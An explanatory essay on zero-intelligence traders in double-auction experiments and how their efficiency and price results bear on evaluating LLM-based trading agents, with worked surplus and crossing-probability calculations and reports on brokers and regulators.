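# Zero-intelligence traders and the testing of autonomous AI trading agents

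## Double auctions, random traders and the question for AI testing

A zero-intelligence trader is a computer program that quotes random prices in a market. It does not observe other traders, remember past trades, learn or seek profit. Economists use such programs to find out how much of a market's performance comes from its trading rules and how much from the people trading in it. The term goes back to *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993), in which Gode and Sunder replaced the human participants of a laboratory market with random programs and found that the market still captured nearly all the available gains from trade.

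That finding now matters for testing AI trading agents. Companies offer agents built on large language models that place orders on their own, and researchers test such agents by letting them trade with one another. If a market of these agents runs efficiently, what can researchers conclude about the agents?

### How a double auction works

Most exchanges for securities, commodities and energy use some form of double auction (Pennanen, 2026, *Social welfare and price discovery in double auction markets*). Buyers post bids, sellers post asks, and a trade happens when a bid meets or exceeds an ask. Some exchanges collect orders for a while and then clear them together. They sort the bids from the highest down and the asks from the lowest up, and set one price where the two lines cross (Aldridge, 2026, *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*). In a continuous double auction, a trade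 can happen at any moment, usually at the price of the earlier quote, so a single session produces different prices.

Each trader has a reservation value, which is the most a buyer would pay for a unit or the least a seller would accept (the seller's cost). On a real exchange, only the traders could know these values, and even they may not. In a laboratory, the experimenter assigns them. A buyer with a value of $2.50 who pays $2.10 earns $0.40, and a seller with a cost of $1.50 who receives $2.10 earns $0.60. Because the experimenter knows every reservation value, they can calculate the most the traders could have earned in total and compare it with what they did earn.

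*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) uses a market small enough to work through by hand. It follows a design that the economist Vernon Smith published in 1962. There are 11 buyers and 11 sellers, and each may trade one unit per round. The buyers' values run from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of $0.25, and so do the sellers' costs. No trader knows anyone else's value or cost.

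The buyers, ranked from highest value to lowest, form a demand schedule that falls by $0.25 with each further unit. The sellers, ranked from lowest cost to highest, form a supply schedule that rises by the same amount. At a price of $2.10, five buyers have values above the price but six sellers have costs below it, so one seller is left over and has a reason to ask for less. At $1.90, six buyers but only five sellers are willing to trade, so the leftover buyer has a reason to bid more. The numbers match only at $2.00, with six on each side. This is the competitive equilibrium price, at which the quantity buyers want equals the quantity sellers offer, and the equilibrium quantity is six trades. Many markets have a range of equilibrium prices, which is why *An `Inverse' Experimental Framework to Estimate Market Efficiency* (2026) defines the equilibrium as an interval. Here the interval is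 a single price because the sixth buyer and the sixth seller have the same reservation value.

| Place in line | Buyer's value | Seller's cost | Surplus if they trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.25 | $0.75 | $2.50 |
| 2 | $3.00 | $1.00 | $2.00 |
| 3 | $2.75 | $1.25 | $1.50 |
| 4 | $2.50 | $1.50 | $1.00 |
| 5 | $2.25 | $1.75 | $0.50 |
| 6 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $0.00 |
| 7 | $1.75 | $2.25 | –$0.50 |
| 11 | $0.75 | $3.25 | –$2.50 |

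The surplus of a trade is the total gain to the buyer and seller. If the buyer's value is *v*, the seller's cost is *c* and the price is *p*, the buyer gains *v* – *p* and the seller gains *p* – *c*, for a total of *v* – *c*. The price therefore determines how the surplus is divided but doesn't affect its size. The surpluses from the first six rows of the table add up to $7.50, the largest total this market can produce. The sixth trade adds nothing, so five trades among the ten people in the first five rows already yield all of it.

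The total depends only on which buyers and which sellers trade, so it does not matter who trades with whom inside that group either. The five highest values sum to $13.75 and the five lowest costs to $6.25, so the total is $7.50 however the ten are paired.

Allocative efficiency is the surplus that the traders realise as a share of the largest surplus possible. If the buyer with a value of $1.75 gets a unit instead of the buyer with a value of $2.25, total surplus falls by $0.50 and efficiency falls to 93%. If all 22 people trade, efficiency is zero, since the values and the costs each sum to $22. This can happen even when nobody makes a loss, because each buyer could trade with the seller whose cost equals the buyer's value, and every pair would break even. A rule against losing money therefore does not guarantee an efficient market, and a high score from traders who follow no other rule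 needs an explanation.

Efficiency can also be high when one side gets nearly all the gains from trade. Suppose the five buyers with the highest values each buy from one of the five sellers with the lowest costs, and each pays $0.10 less than their value. The buyers gain $0.50 in total, the sellers gain $7.00, and efficiency is 100%.

### What Smith found with human traders

In economic theory, a market in competitive equilibrium realises the whole surplus. Struski and colleagues observe that the theory assumes this equilibrium without explaining how traders who know only their own values would reach it. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite gave some reason for doubt in 1983. They proved that when one buyer and one seller hold private values with overlapping ranges, no trading procedure can be fully efficient, make honest reporting worthwhile, leave neither side worse off for taking part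 and need no outside subsidy all at once. Aldridge takes this as the starting point for the whole field of market design, in which every set of trading rules has to give something up.

Smith had already tested this with people. His volunteers traded by calling out bids and offers over several rounds, and nobody told them the equilibrium price. Struski and colleagues report that in his 22-trader market, the average price was $1.80 in the first round, then $1.86, $2.02, $2.03 and $2.03 in the next four.

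Price dispersion also fell. Smith measured it as α = 100 × σ₀ / P₀, where P₀ is the equilibrium price and σ₀ is the standard deviation of transaction prices around it. α fell from 11.8 in the first round to 3.5 in the last, so the typical distance from the $2.00 equilibrium price shrank from about 24 cents to 7.

The first three rounds had five trades each, the fourth had seven and the fifth had six. The five-trade rounds could have realised the full surplus of $7.50 despite their lower volume. The seven-trade round could have realised at most $7.00, because a seventh trade has to bring in a buyer with a value of $1.75 or less and a seller with a cost of $2.25 or more. Volume is therefore a poor proxy for efficiency, and so are prices, which do not enter into the surplus.

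In 2026, Pennanen writes that experiments of this kind converge to the equilibrium "with remarkable reliability", and still treats the reason as a question for theory. One natural explanation is that people watch the quotes, notice what others have paid, hold out for a better price and learn from one round to the next. If that fully explained the convergence, traders who could do none of these things should do badly.

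### Becker's irrational consumers and the zero-intelligence programs

The idea of removing rationality from an economic model to see what remains is older than computer simulation. Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, traces it to a 1962 paper by Gary Becker, published the same year as Smith's experiments. Becker showed that demand curves slope downward and supply curves slope upward even when market participants behave irrationally and in some respects at random.

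A consumer with income *I* can afford at most *I*/*p* units of a good priced at *p*. If the consumer picks a quantity at random, with every affordable amount equally likely, average purchases are *I*/(2*p*), so doubling the price halves them. The spending limit produces the downward-sloping demand that textbooks usually attribute to rational choice, even though the consumer never weighs costs against benefits.

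Becker's approach was hard to take further with pen and paper, and Ladley credits simulation with reviving it. Gode and Sunder set up a continuous double auction with twelve traders and ran it once with business students and again with programs. The computer picked programs at random and let each one quote a price, drawn with equal probability from the whole numbers between 1 and 200. The programs came in two types:

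- Unconstrained zero-intelligence traders (ZI-U) quote any price in the range, including prices at which they would lose money.
- Constrained zero-intelligence traders (ZI-C) also quote at random, but never at a price that would mean a loss. A buyer stays at or below its value and a seller stays at or above its cost.

In the 22-trader market, a ZI-U buyer with a value of $2.25 might bid $3.00 and lose up to $0.75. A ZI-C buyer with the same value would never bid above $2.25, but it chooses its bid at random within that limit. If a seller is already asking $1.00, it might bid $0.40 and miss a bargain, or bid $2.20 and get the unit for $1.00.

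Students and ZI-C traders trade under the same rules, so any difference in their results has to come from what the students know and how they think. ZI-C and ZI-U traders both bid at random and differ only in that ZI-C traders are banned from trading at a loss. Gode and Sunder report that this ban was enough to bring efficiency close to 100%, and they conclude that efficiency in a double auction comes largely from its structure, "independent of traders' motivation, intelligence, or learning".

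The subtitle of their paper more carefully calls the market a "partial substitute" for individual rationality. Economists use "individual rationality" to mean refusing trades that leave one worse off, and a ZI-C trader is rational in that sense. The program needs its own value as an input and must trade within that limit, whoever imposes the constraint. This matters for AI agents because a trading agent that misreads its client's limits does not meet even this standard.

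### Two findings that are easy to confuse

Gode and Sunder measured efficiency and prices in small laboratory-style auctions, using reservation values they had chosen. They did not study real stock markets, although popular accounts often credit them with showing that random traders reproduce the behaviour of those markets. The abstract of their 1993 paper makes no claim about financial data.

The claim about stock markets comes from later models of the limit order book, the list of unfilled buy and sell orders that most modern exchanges keep. Each trade in Gode and Sunder's auction cancelled all standing quotes, but in an order book, as Ladley explains, the remaining orders stay until someone cancels or fills them. Researchers simulated random orders entering such a book and found that it reproduced some stylised facts, the statistical regularities that appear across many financial markets.

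A stylised fact is a pattern in recorded prices and orders, so anyone with exchange data can check it. Measuring efficiency requires traders' reservation values, which exchange data do not contain. A simulation can therefore match a real stock's price swings closely without showing whether the shares went to the people who valued them most.

### The argument about AI agents

The laboratory finding suggests an argument against judging AI trading agents by the result of the market in which they trade. Random traders can produce a good market result, so a good result does not show that the traders are intelligent.

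Struski and colleagues propose to judge agents in roughly this way. They count a language model as aligned with the double auction if markets made up of such agents match the results that human traders achieve in it. Their agents did worse than Smith's volunteers, so the question of how to interpret a good result did not arise.

The opening premise is an experimental finding, and how widely it holds depends on what "a good market result" means. Efficiency, stable prices and realistic volatility are different results, and random traders may produce one but not another. The second sentence seems to follow for any market-level statistic (a number computed over the whole market) that random traders match, because if mindless programs and expert traders both score 99%, the score does not distinguish them.

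Ladley's account of the method also supports the inference that whatever a market of random traders fails to reproduce must depend partly on how traders behave, because the trading rules alone cannot produce it. A replacement test relies on this inference. An experimenter reruns the same market with one or all of the agents swapped for zero-intelligence traders and looks for what changes. A bad result can therefore be informative about the agents even where a good one would not be. If random programs come close to 100% efficiency and a group of AI agents reaches 60% under the same rules, the agents are doing something that costs money.

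The last sentence goes further than the evidence for the other two. People judge agents for many purposes besides proving intelligence. An exchange operator may care about efficiency regardless of what produces it. A customer cares about their own account, so they need a measure of the individual agent, such as its profit or its order log. Aldridge draws another lesson from the same experiments: since market structure largely determines the results, the rules matter even more when the traders are software with opaque objectives and strategies. That is advice about designing markets, and someone could accept it and still want to test every agent before letting it trade.

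### How far AI agents trade on their own

Until recently, language-model traders (trading agents whose decisions a large language model makes) were mostly a research subject, but in 2026 they reached ordinary investors. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reported at the end of September that the US broker Robinhood was giving all of its roughly 29 million customers access to agents that run on OpenAI or Anthropic models. A customer can type a simple instruction, such as to buy $200 of a stock, or set up a routine that checks the market every morning and trades when certain conditions hold. The agent has its own account. Customers can cap the size of its trades and can choose whether to approve each trade or let the agent trade without approval.

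Customers who have access to trading agents don't necessarily use them. More than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents through a more technical version that Robinhood released in May. The company also counted nearly 30 million agent transactions a day, or about 200 per account. That rate is so high that the figure may well include more than completed trades.

Other firms let customers connect an outside assistant. Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange, has done so since June, within limits that the user sets, and the German broker Scalable Capital followed, according to The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026). Professional traders told St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, that the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships would keep them employed for a while. For now, the autonomous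 agents that the public can buy trade mainly at retail brokers and crypto exchanges, alongside humans and older algorithms. Experiments in which every trader is a language model simulate a market that does not yet exist on any large exchange.

Regulators have started to look at AI trading agents, so far mostly by asking questions. FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokers, has warned that these agents can act beyond their authority. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) reported that by July members of Congress were questioning the Securities and Exchange Commission about the safety of such trading. Outside the United States, officials from the Bundesbank, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, Japan's Financial Services Agency and the Bank for International Settlements were scheduled to appear on a June panel at the Point Zero Forum, *The governance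 of agentic AI and frontier models in financial services*.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees US derivatives markets, has gone furthest in public. The CFTC (2026) announced a series of roundtables in a release of 21 September and devoted the first, on 28 October, to artificial intelligence and agentic finance. One of its two sessions dealt with agents that carry out transactions for market participants and the requirements that might apply to them. EconoTimes' *CFTC to Examine Super Intelligence Trading Agents at Oct. 28 Forum* (2026) noted that the agenda included no regulatory decision.

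The commission's chairman, Michael Selig, raised problems at the forum that a measure of overall market efficiency would not settle. According to EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026), Selig asked who is responsible for what an agent does and how a regulator could identify the customer behind its trades. He also said that agents built on similar models might make correlated trades. Gode and Sunder's programs could not do that, because each one drew its prices independently.

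## How random traders capture most of the gains from trade

Gode and Sunder's random traders began as an entry in a classroom contest. Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, recalls that the press blamed program trading for the 1987 stock market crash. He doubted this and set up a course on program trading at Carnegie Mellon University. The students, mostly MBAs, first traded with one another by keyboard, and then each wrote a program to trade in their place. They wanted to compete against a program written by their teachers, so Gode and Sunder wrote the constrained zero-intelligence trader (ZI-C), whose strategy took up a single line of code.

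Twelve copies of this program, trading only with one another, captured about 99% of the surplus, almost the same share as the students had. Gode and Sunder thought their software must be faulty and spent months checking it. They found many bugs, but none that changed the result.

### The 1993 experiment

The published experiment had six buyers and six sellers, each of whom could trade several units. Gode and Sunder ran it with five sets of supply and demand schedules. A trading period lasted 30 seconds for the programs and four minutes for the students.

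*Agent-Based Models and Human Subject Experiments* (Duffy, 2006) sets out the market's rules, some of which turned out to matter a great deal. The only quotes that count are the highest bid and the lowest ask since the last trade. Each trade is for one unit, after which the computer deletes all other quotes and the bidding starts again. Traders with several units must trade them in order, starting with the one on which they could gain the most.

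Duffy also gives the average efficiency for each type of trader:

| Traders | Average efficiency | Surplus lost |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained programs (ZI-U) | 78.3% | 21.7% |
| Constrained programs (ZI-C) | 98.7% | 1.3% |
| Students | 97.6% | 2.4% |

The ban on trading at a loss recovers 20.4 of the 21.7 percentage points that the unconstrained programs lose, so even the best possible traders could have beaten the constrained programs by only 1.3 points on this measure. Gode and Sunder conclude that human motivation and cognition have an effect of "a second-order magnitude at best". The students scored slightly lower than the constrained programs, but a one-point gap this close to 100% could have many causes and doesn't show that they were worse traders.

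The 78.3% efficiency would not hold in every market. Programs that accept losses keep trading until they run out of units or time, so their efficiency depends on how much the extra trades reduce the total gains. In Smith's 22-trader market, a long enough session of ZI-U trading would end with all 11 buyers holding a unit and an efficiency of zero. On average, such trades reduced the gains less in the five markets of the 1993 experiment.

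### Why random quotes meet

A short calculation makes the success of the constrained programs less surprising. Prices run from 0 to 1. A buyer with value *v* bids at random between 0 and *v*, and a seller with a lower cost *c* asks at random between *c* and 1. They trade if the bid is at least as high as the ask.

Suppose the buyer bids *b*. If *b* is below *c*, the seller cannot ask for so little and there is no trade. If *b* is above *c*, the ask is at or below *b* with probability (*b* – *c*) / (1 – *c*). Averaging this over all the bids that the buyer might make gives the probability that one pair of quotes crosses:

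P = (*v* – *c*)² / (2*v*(1 – *c*))

For a buyer with a value of 0.8 and a seller with a cost of 0.2, the chance of a trade on one attempt is 0.36 / 1.28, or about 0.28. If both draw new prices after each failure, the chance that they fail ten times in a row is 0.72¹⁰, or about 0.04. The chance that they trade within ten attempts is therefore about 0.96, even though neither program learns anything from the failed attempts.

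Programs tend to make the valuable trades because the numerator of the formula is the square of the surplus, so pairs with a lot to gain are much more likely to trade. A buyer with a value of 0.55 and a seller with a cost of 0.45 have a surplus of only 0.10, and their quotes cross less than 2% of the time. After ten attempts they have a 15% chance of having traded, and the market loses little if they never do.

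Competition between buyers has a similar effect. The seller with a cost of 0.2 is twice as likely to cross quotes with the buyer who values the unit at 0.8 as with the one who values it at 0.55 (a probability of 0.28 against 0.14). Tubaro (2009), in *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*, points out that the double auction adds to this advantage, because only the highest bid and the lowest ask stand at any moment. Buyers with high values can outbid other buyers, and sellers with low costs can undercut other sellers. The traders who should trade at the equilibrium price therefore tend to find partners first.

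In the worst outcome for Smith's 22-trader market, everybody trades and breaks even. The no-loss rule alone would permit this outcome, but random quoting under double auction rules makes it very unlikely.

### Where the remaining surplus goes

Gode and Sunder's *What Makes Markets Allocationally Efficient?* (1997) examines which rules produce the high efficiency. As Sunder and Ladley both recount, the paper traces lost surplus to losing trades, missed trades and displacement. Displacement happens when an extramarginal trader, who would not trade at the equilibrium price, takes the place of an intramarginal trader, who would.

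The no-loss rule prevents losing trades as long as traders are free to refuse an offer. Missed trades become rarer when traders can quote over several rounds, as in the calculation above. Some missed trades, such as the sixth trade in the 22-trader market, would have added nothing to the gains from trade.

Displacement is harder to prevent because both the buyer and the seller gain from the trade. In the 22-trader market, 6.7% of the surplus is lost when the buyer with a value of $1.75 displaces the buyer with a value of $2.25. The loss halves if the displaced buyer then buys from the seller with a cost of $2.00, who would otherwise not have traded.

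Sunder describes a simplified market for working out how bad displacement gets. One seller has a cost of 0 and one buyer has a value of 1, so a trade between them would produce the whole surplus. The market also has unlimited extra buyers with a low value and extra sellers with a high cost. The extra buyers alone are enough to show the effect.

The extra buyers value the unit at β. Everyone quotes at random within their limits, and then the highest bid meets the lowest ask. With so many extra buyers, one of them always bids almost exactly β. An extra buyer therefore gets the unit if the high-value buyer bids below β and the seller asks for β or less, which happens with probability β². The high-value buyer gets it by bidding more than β and at least as much as the ask, which happens with probability (1 – β²)/2. If neither happens, everyone quotes again. An extra buyer thus ends up with the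 unit with probability 2β² / (1 + β²), which reduces the gains from trade by 1 – β.

| Value of the extra buyers (β) | Chance of displacement | Surplus lost if it happens | Expected efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | 0.9 | 98% |
| 0.3 | 17% | 0.7 | 88% |
| 0.6 | 53% | 0.4 | 79% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 0.1 | 91% |

Buyers with very low values would reduce efficiency the most if they won, but they rarely do, while buyers with values close to 1 win most of the time and reduce it only slightly. The 1997 paper describes this as an inverse relationship between the size of an efficiency loss and its probability, and uses it to explain why the shape of the extramarginal supply and demand matters. Efficiency is lowest when the buyers' values are somewhere in the middle. The minimum here is about 79%, in line with the roughly 80% that Sunder gives for the full model. The loss is smaller when there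 are fewer extramarginal traders.

Random traders therefore do not reach 99% efficiency in every double auction. Their efficiency also depends on seemingly harmless details of the rules. Duffy describes a 2004 paper in which Gode and Sunder imposed a price ceiling above the equilibrium price. The ceiling made ZI-C markets less efficient because buyers with high values could no longer outbid the others so easily. Standard theory predicts that such a ceiling should make no difference, but experiments with people had also found a loss of efficiency.

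Ladley reports that collecting all the quotes before matching any of them raised efficiency in the 1997 simulations, though it slowed price discovery. More sophisticated programs show a similar difference. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009) describes work by Phelps and colleagues, who let the mix of trading strategies evolve until it settled. The auction that cleared all its orders together reached 100% efficiency, compared with 98% for the continuous auction.

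### A new chance after every trade

The crossing calculation assumed that both traders draw new prices after each failed attempt. LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2008), in *Allocative efficiency and traders' protection under zero intelligence behavior*, show how much this assumption matters. They noticed that Gode and Sunder listed deleting all quotes after each trade as one of three choices made to simplify the software. The deletion lets a random trader who bid far too low draw again. LiCalzi and colleagues call this full resampling.

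Each simulated market had 200 traders, each of whom could buy or sell one unit. Values and costs were random numbers between 0 and 1, and every trader followed the ZI-C rule. In one version, the computer cleared the quotes after each trade and sent their owners back into the queue. In the other, each trader quoted once, and the quote stayed in the book until someone accepted it or the session ended. Each version ran 500 times.

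| | Quotes cleared after each trade | Quotes kept |
|---|---|---|
| Mean efficiency | 0.910 | 0.497 |
| Lowest run | 0.759 | 0.246 |
| Highest run | 0.978 | 0.684 |

The worst run with resampling was better than the best run without it, because a single random bid is often too low. The equilibrium price in these markets is close to 0.5. A buyer with a value of 0.8 should get a unit, but a single random bid between 0 and 0.8 has a 62.5% chance of falling below 0.5. About half of the buyers have values above the equilibrium price, but only about 15% of all buyers would bid above it on their one attempt.

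LiCalzi and colleagues consider their 0.910 a replication of the 1993 result, although it is lower than 98.7%. Unlike the 1993 markets, theirs had many traders whose values and costs lay close to the equilibrium price, and a session ended as soon as the queue was empty. In 1993 the programs had a fixed 30 seconds, and if everyone had quoted and nobody had traded, the computer cleared the quotes and started a new queue. A computer can process many quotes in 30 seconds, so a program with an unsold unit probably got to quote many times.

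Random traders don't need the whole order book cleared after every trade to trade efficiently. LiCalzi and colleagues also tested rules that clear the book only with a certain probability, and rules based on a price band around the best quotes. Several were about as efficient as full resampling when the resampling rate was well chosen.

This result supports the claim that efficiency comes from the market's rules rather than the traders' skill, since changing the rules nearly halved efficiency while the traders stayed the same. But the claim can no longer cover double auctions in general. Most modern exchanges keep unfilled orders, and a person whose bid has gone stale can cancel it and try a better price. The software in the 1993 auction did this for everybody, but on an exchange that keeps its orders, traders have to do it themselves, and those who know when to do it have an advantage.

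*Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* supports this reading. It confirms that the no-loss rule is not enough to make a continuous double auction efficient without resampling. It also finds that traders who learn achieve much higher efficiency than random traders when there is no resampling, but slightly lower efficiency when there is. Gode and Sunder's finding that intelligence adds almost nothing thus holds for an auction with resampling, which repeatedly gives unintelligent traders another chance.

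The same efficiency score can mean different things under different market rules, so AI agents need to be compared with random programs in the same market. An efficiency of 90% is little evidence of the agents' skill if random programs reach 91%, but considerable evidence if they reach 50%. The random programs also need as many opportunities to quote as the agents have. Otherwise the comparison measures persistence as well as judgment.

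### Resale, linked markets and two-good economies

Under the 1993 rules, a program that bought a unit could not resell it, even to a buyer who valued it more. LiCalzi and colleagues explain that this ban keeps the problem from becoming trivial. Leonid Hurwicz, Roy Radner and Stanley Reiter had already shown in 1975 that random trading leads to an efficient allocation if traders never accept a loss and may retrade without limit, as long as the trades have no side effects on others. LiCalzi and colleagues regard this as the first use of zero-intelligence behaviour in economic theory, before it had that name.

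If a buyer who values a unit at $1.75 holds it and another buyer values it at $2.25, both would gain from a resale at any price in between. Random quotes will eventually land on such a price. Every trade moves the unit to someone who values it at least as much, and trading stops only when nobody would pay more for it than its owner would accept.

*Convergence of Double Auctions to Pareto Optimal Allocations in the Edgeworth Box* (Gode, Spear and Sunder, 2004) applied random trading to an economy without fixed reservation values. There are two goods, and each trader owns some of both. How much of one good a trader would give up for a unit of the other depends on their current holdings, so it changes with every trade. The programs propose random exchange rates that would leave them no worse off, swap a small amount, and start again from their new holdings.

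In all four simulated economies, the programs ended up within one small trade of the contract curve, the set of allocations at which no further exchange could benefit one side without harming the other. This would be expected from the 1975 result, since the programs can buy and sell the same good repeatedly.

Over 100 runs of each economy, the programs' final allocations clustered around a point on the contract curve near, but not at, the competitive equilibrium that theory predicts. All points on the curve are efficient, but they differ in how much each side gains.

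Gode and colleagues also ran one session with 28 people, who walked around a room and swapped red and green chips. One group finished with an average of 93% of the utility it would have had in competitive equilibrium, and the other with 110%. The comparison is loose because the people traded in pairs, not in a double auction. Twenty-six of them ended better off, one broke even and one ended worse off, which cannot happen to a ZI-C program.

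Results are less favourable when a trader has to handle more than one trade at a time. Ladley reports that a 2000 study by Antoni Bosch-Domènech and Sunder found lower efficiency when random traders took part in several linked markets. Gode and colleagues cite the same work as an extension of the original result to interacting markets. The two descriptions are compatible, because efficiency can fall and still be fairly high, but they give different impressions of how widely the original result applies.

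Duffy describes a market, designed by Mark Van Boening and Nathaniel Wilcox, in which sellers pay a large cost to take part and do not know in advance how many units they will sell or how many other sellers will enter. People were much less efficient here than in an ordinary double auction, and zero-intelligence traders did significantly worse than people. An ordinary ZI-C program can avoid a loss by comparing the price with its value or cost for the unit, but in this market whether a sale makes a profit also depends on later sales.

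### Who enforces the no-loss rule?

The most disputed part of the 1993 paper is the rule that separates ZI-C from ZI-U traders. Gode and Sunder called it a budget constraint and a form of market discipline, which makes it part of the market. They argued that traders who deal at a loss would be unable to settle their accounts, and exchanges do require settlement. In the simulations, the software enforced the limit and the trading programs could not override it. If one accepts this view, the market's rules account for the 20-point difference in efficiency between ZI-U and ZI-C traders.

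Gjerstad and Shachat reject this interpretation in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*. An exchange has good reason to stop buyers from bidding more money than they have, but no reason to stop them from bidding more than the good is worth to them. A buyer who has $5.00 and values a unit at $2.25 would be foolish to bid $3.00, but could pay. The exchange couldn't prevent such a bid anyway, because it doesn't know the buyer's value. Gjerstad and Shachat remark that enforcement would require interrogations, searches and the confiscation of surplus cash.

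Gjerstad and Shachat add that a budget can't explain ZI-C behaviour when a buyer wants several units. Suppose the first unit is worth $10 to the buyer and the second $6. A total budget of $16 would still let the buyer bid $15 for the first unit and lose money on it. A ZI-C trader can't bid more for any unit than that unit is worth, and no spending limit imposes that rule. Gjerstad and Shachat conclude that the rule is individual rationality, a property of the trader, and they see the experiment as evidence that behaviour matters for efficiency, since ZI-U traders lack this property and do badly.

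Tubaro agrees that the rule is not a budget constraint, but thinks that an earlier version of Gjerstad and Shachat's argument assumes too much about the programs, because it derives each buyer's demand by assuming that the buyer maximises utility. Random traders were supposed to make that assumption unnecessary. A ZI-C buyer only avoids trades that would make it worse off, so it may pay $2.20 for a unit that it could have bought for $1.00.

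Tubaro also sees some rationality in the requirement to trade the best unit first. Her example is a household described in 1844 by Jules Dupuit, a French engineer. The household values its first two hectolitres of water, for personal needs, at 50 francs each and the last 80, for a fountain, at 1 franc each. A consumer who buys the water for personal needs first has ranked their needs. In the 1993 market the software did this ranking for the programs, and Duffy thinks the ranking was quite important to the results.

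Gjerstad and Shachat have the better argument about where the no-loss rule comes from, and Sunder now seems close to their view. In 2004, Gode and colleagues wrote that random traders have "just enough rationality to stay within their opportunity sets", or that market rules keep them there. In 2023, Sunder described the no-loss condition as a weak form of individual rationality and said that traders need the judgment to avoid losses. He still considers it so weak that it is hard to distinguish from the limits that markets impose.

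How weak this assumption is depends on the trader. Duffy notes that people in experiments sometimes bid more than their value even when they know it exactly. He thinks it may be more demanding to assume that traders know their values and costs perfectly and always remember which units they have already traded. A program reads these numbers from memory, but people and firms have to work them out, and some go bankrupt.

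Part of the 1993 result holds whether the no-loss rule belongs to the market or to the trader. The students and the ZI-C programs both reached close to 100% efficiency, so whatever the students knew beyond "do not trade at a loss" added nothing measurable in those markets. The dispute is about whether the market or the trader explains the much larger difference between ZI-U and ZI-C traders.

### The no-loss rule for an AI agent

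A ZI-C buyer cannot bid more than the value it has been assigned. An exchange cannot enforce that rule on an AI agent that buys for a client, because it can see the order and check that the account has enough money, but it cannot see what the client thinks the purchase is worth. A limit on trade size, such as the one Robinhood offers its customers, caps how much an agent can spend but does not stop it from overpaying.

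If the client names a maximum price, the broker or the agent's developer can enforce it with ordinary software that rejects any bid above the limit. The agent then satisfies the ZI-C rule for that purchase, however badly the language model reasons. Without this check, the limit is only an instruction to the model, which may misread it, apply it to the wrong order or lose track of what it has already bought. Duffy thought the 1993 design took for granted that traders would remember their past trades perfectly.

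If software blocks every losing order, even random quotes can produce an efficient market, so high efficiency isn't evidence that the model accounted for its client's limits. Logging the rejected orders gives better evidence because it shows how often the model submitted losing orders. A tester can then run the same market without the check to measure how much money those orders would have lost.

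Such a check compares the order with a known value, which many real trades lack. A laboratory buyer knows that a unit is worth $2.25, but an investor who buys a share to resell doesn't know what it will fetch, so a filter checking the order can't determine whether the trade will lose money. The client can still set a limit price for software to enforce, but that limit is a forecast and may be wrong.

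## Why efficient trading does not imply converging prices

Because prices do not affect the total surplus, a market can be almost perfectly efficient while its prices fluctuate. Gode and Sunder separately claimed in 1993 that by the end of a trading period, prices among ZI-C traders converge to equilibrium "almost as precisely as the price series from human trader markets does". Gjerstad and Shachat simulated the same kind of trader and concluded that prices do not converge.

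Part of this disagreement is about the word. Brewer, Huang and colleagues (1999), in *On the Behavioral Foundations of the Law of Supply and Demand*, point out that economists have no agreed test of convergence. They have meant at least three things by it:

- The last trade of a period takes place near the equilibrium price, and closer to it than the early trades.
- The average price over a period equals the equilibrium price.
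- After a few periods, prices settle near equilibrium and stay there, so that even the first trade of a period is close.

The last trade between ZI-C traders is usually fairly close to the equilibrium price. Their average price matches equilibrium only when supply and demand are roughly symmetrical, and their prices never settle.

### Why the last trade is usually close

Brewer and colleagues use a market in which the six highest buyer values are 140, 125, 110, 95, 80 and 65, and the six lowest seller costs are 30, 35, 40, 45, 50 and 55. The next buyer values a unit at 50 and the next seller has a cost of 60, so six units trade in equilibrium, at a price between 55 and 60.

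Suppose the buyer with the highest remaining value always trades with the seller with the lowest remaining cost. Economists call this order the Marshallian path. The first trade can happen at any price from 30 to 140, but the sixth only between 55 and 65. Each trade removes a buyer who would pay a lot and a seller who would accept little, so the range of possible prices shrinks even if nobody learns anything. Random traders roughly follow this path because the pairs with the most to gain are the most likely to trade early.

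Brewer and colleagues ran 1,000 periods of this market with ZI-C traders. The average price across all trades was 67.0, with a standard deviation of 23. For the last trade of each period, the average was 52.6, with a standard deviation of 12. The last trades were closer to equilibrium and less scattered, but many were priced in the 40s, well below the equilibrium range. The traders also made about seven trades per period, compared with six at equilibrium, so some trades involved extramarginal traders.

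When a new period begins, all the traders return with their original values and costs, and the range of possible prices widens again. ZI-C traders remember nothing from earlier periods, so their first trade in the hundredth period is as unpredictable as their first trade in the first period.

### When the average price misses equilibrium

Smith's 22-trader market shows how the average price of random traders can match the equilibrium price because of how the market is set up. Suppose the market allows prices from zero to $4.00. The buyer with a value of $3.25 bids between zero and $3.25, and the seller with a cost of $0.75 asks between $0.75 and $4.00, which is the same range mirrored around $2.00. Every other buyer also has a mirror-image seller. A trade at $1.70 is therefore exactly as likely as a trade at $2.30, and the average price is $2.00. This equals the equilibrium price because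 the equilibrium happens to lie in the middle of the prices at which the programs can trade, not because the programs find it.

Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, showed that this coincidence disappears when supply and demand are asymmetric. The average price can then differ greatly from equilibrium, and probability theory predicts the size of the error without a simulation. They concluded that the 1993 price results were artefacts of the markets that Gode and Sunder had chosen. Cliff (2008) summarises the argument in *Market-Based Systems*. Random traders can trade only where the range of bids overlaps with the range of asks. Their average price depends on how quotes are spread over that overlap, so it can differ from the equilibrium price, which depends on where supply and demand cross.

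An extreme case is a market with 10 buyers who each value a unit at 100 and 15 sellers who each have a cost of 50. At any price above 50, five sellers are left without a buyer, so the equilibrium price is 50. ZI-C buyers bid at random between 0 and 100. If the market caps prices at 200, ZI-C sellers ask at random between 50 and 200.

A bid and an ask drawn independently can cross only if both lie between 50 and 100, which happens with probability 1/2 for the bid and 1/3 for the ask. When both do, the bid is higher half the time, so one pair in twelve trades. Among those pairs, the ask is the lower of two random numbers between 50 and 100 and averages 66.7, while the bid is the higher and averages 83.3. The trade takes place at whichever quote came first. If the bid and the ask come first equally often, the average price is 75.

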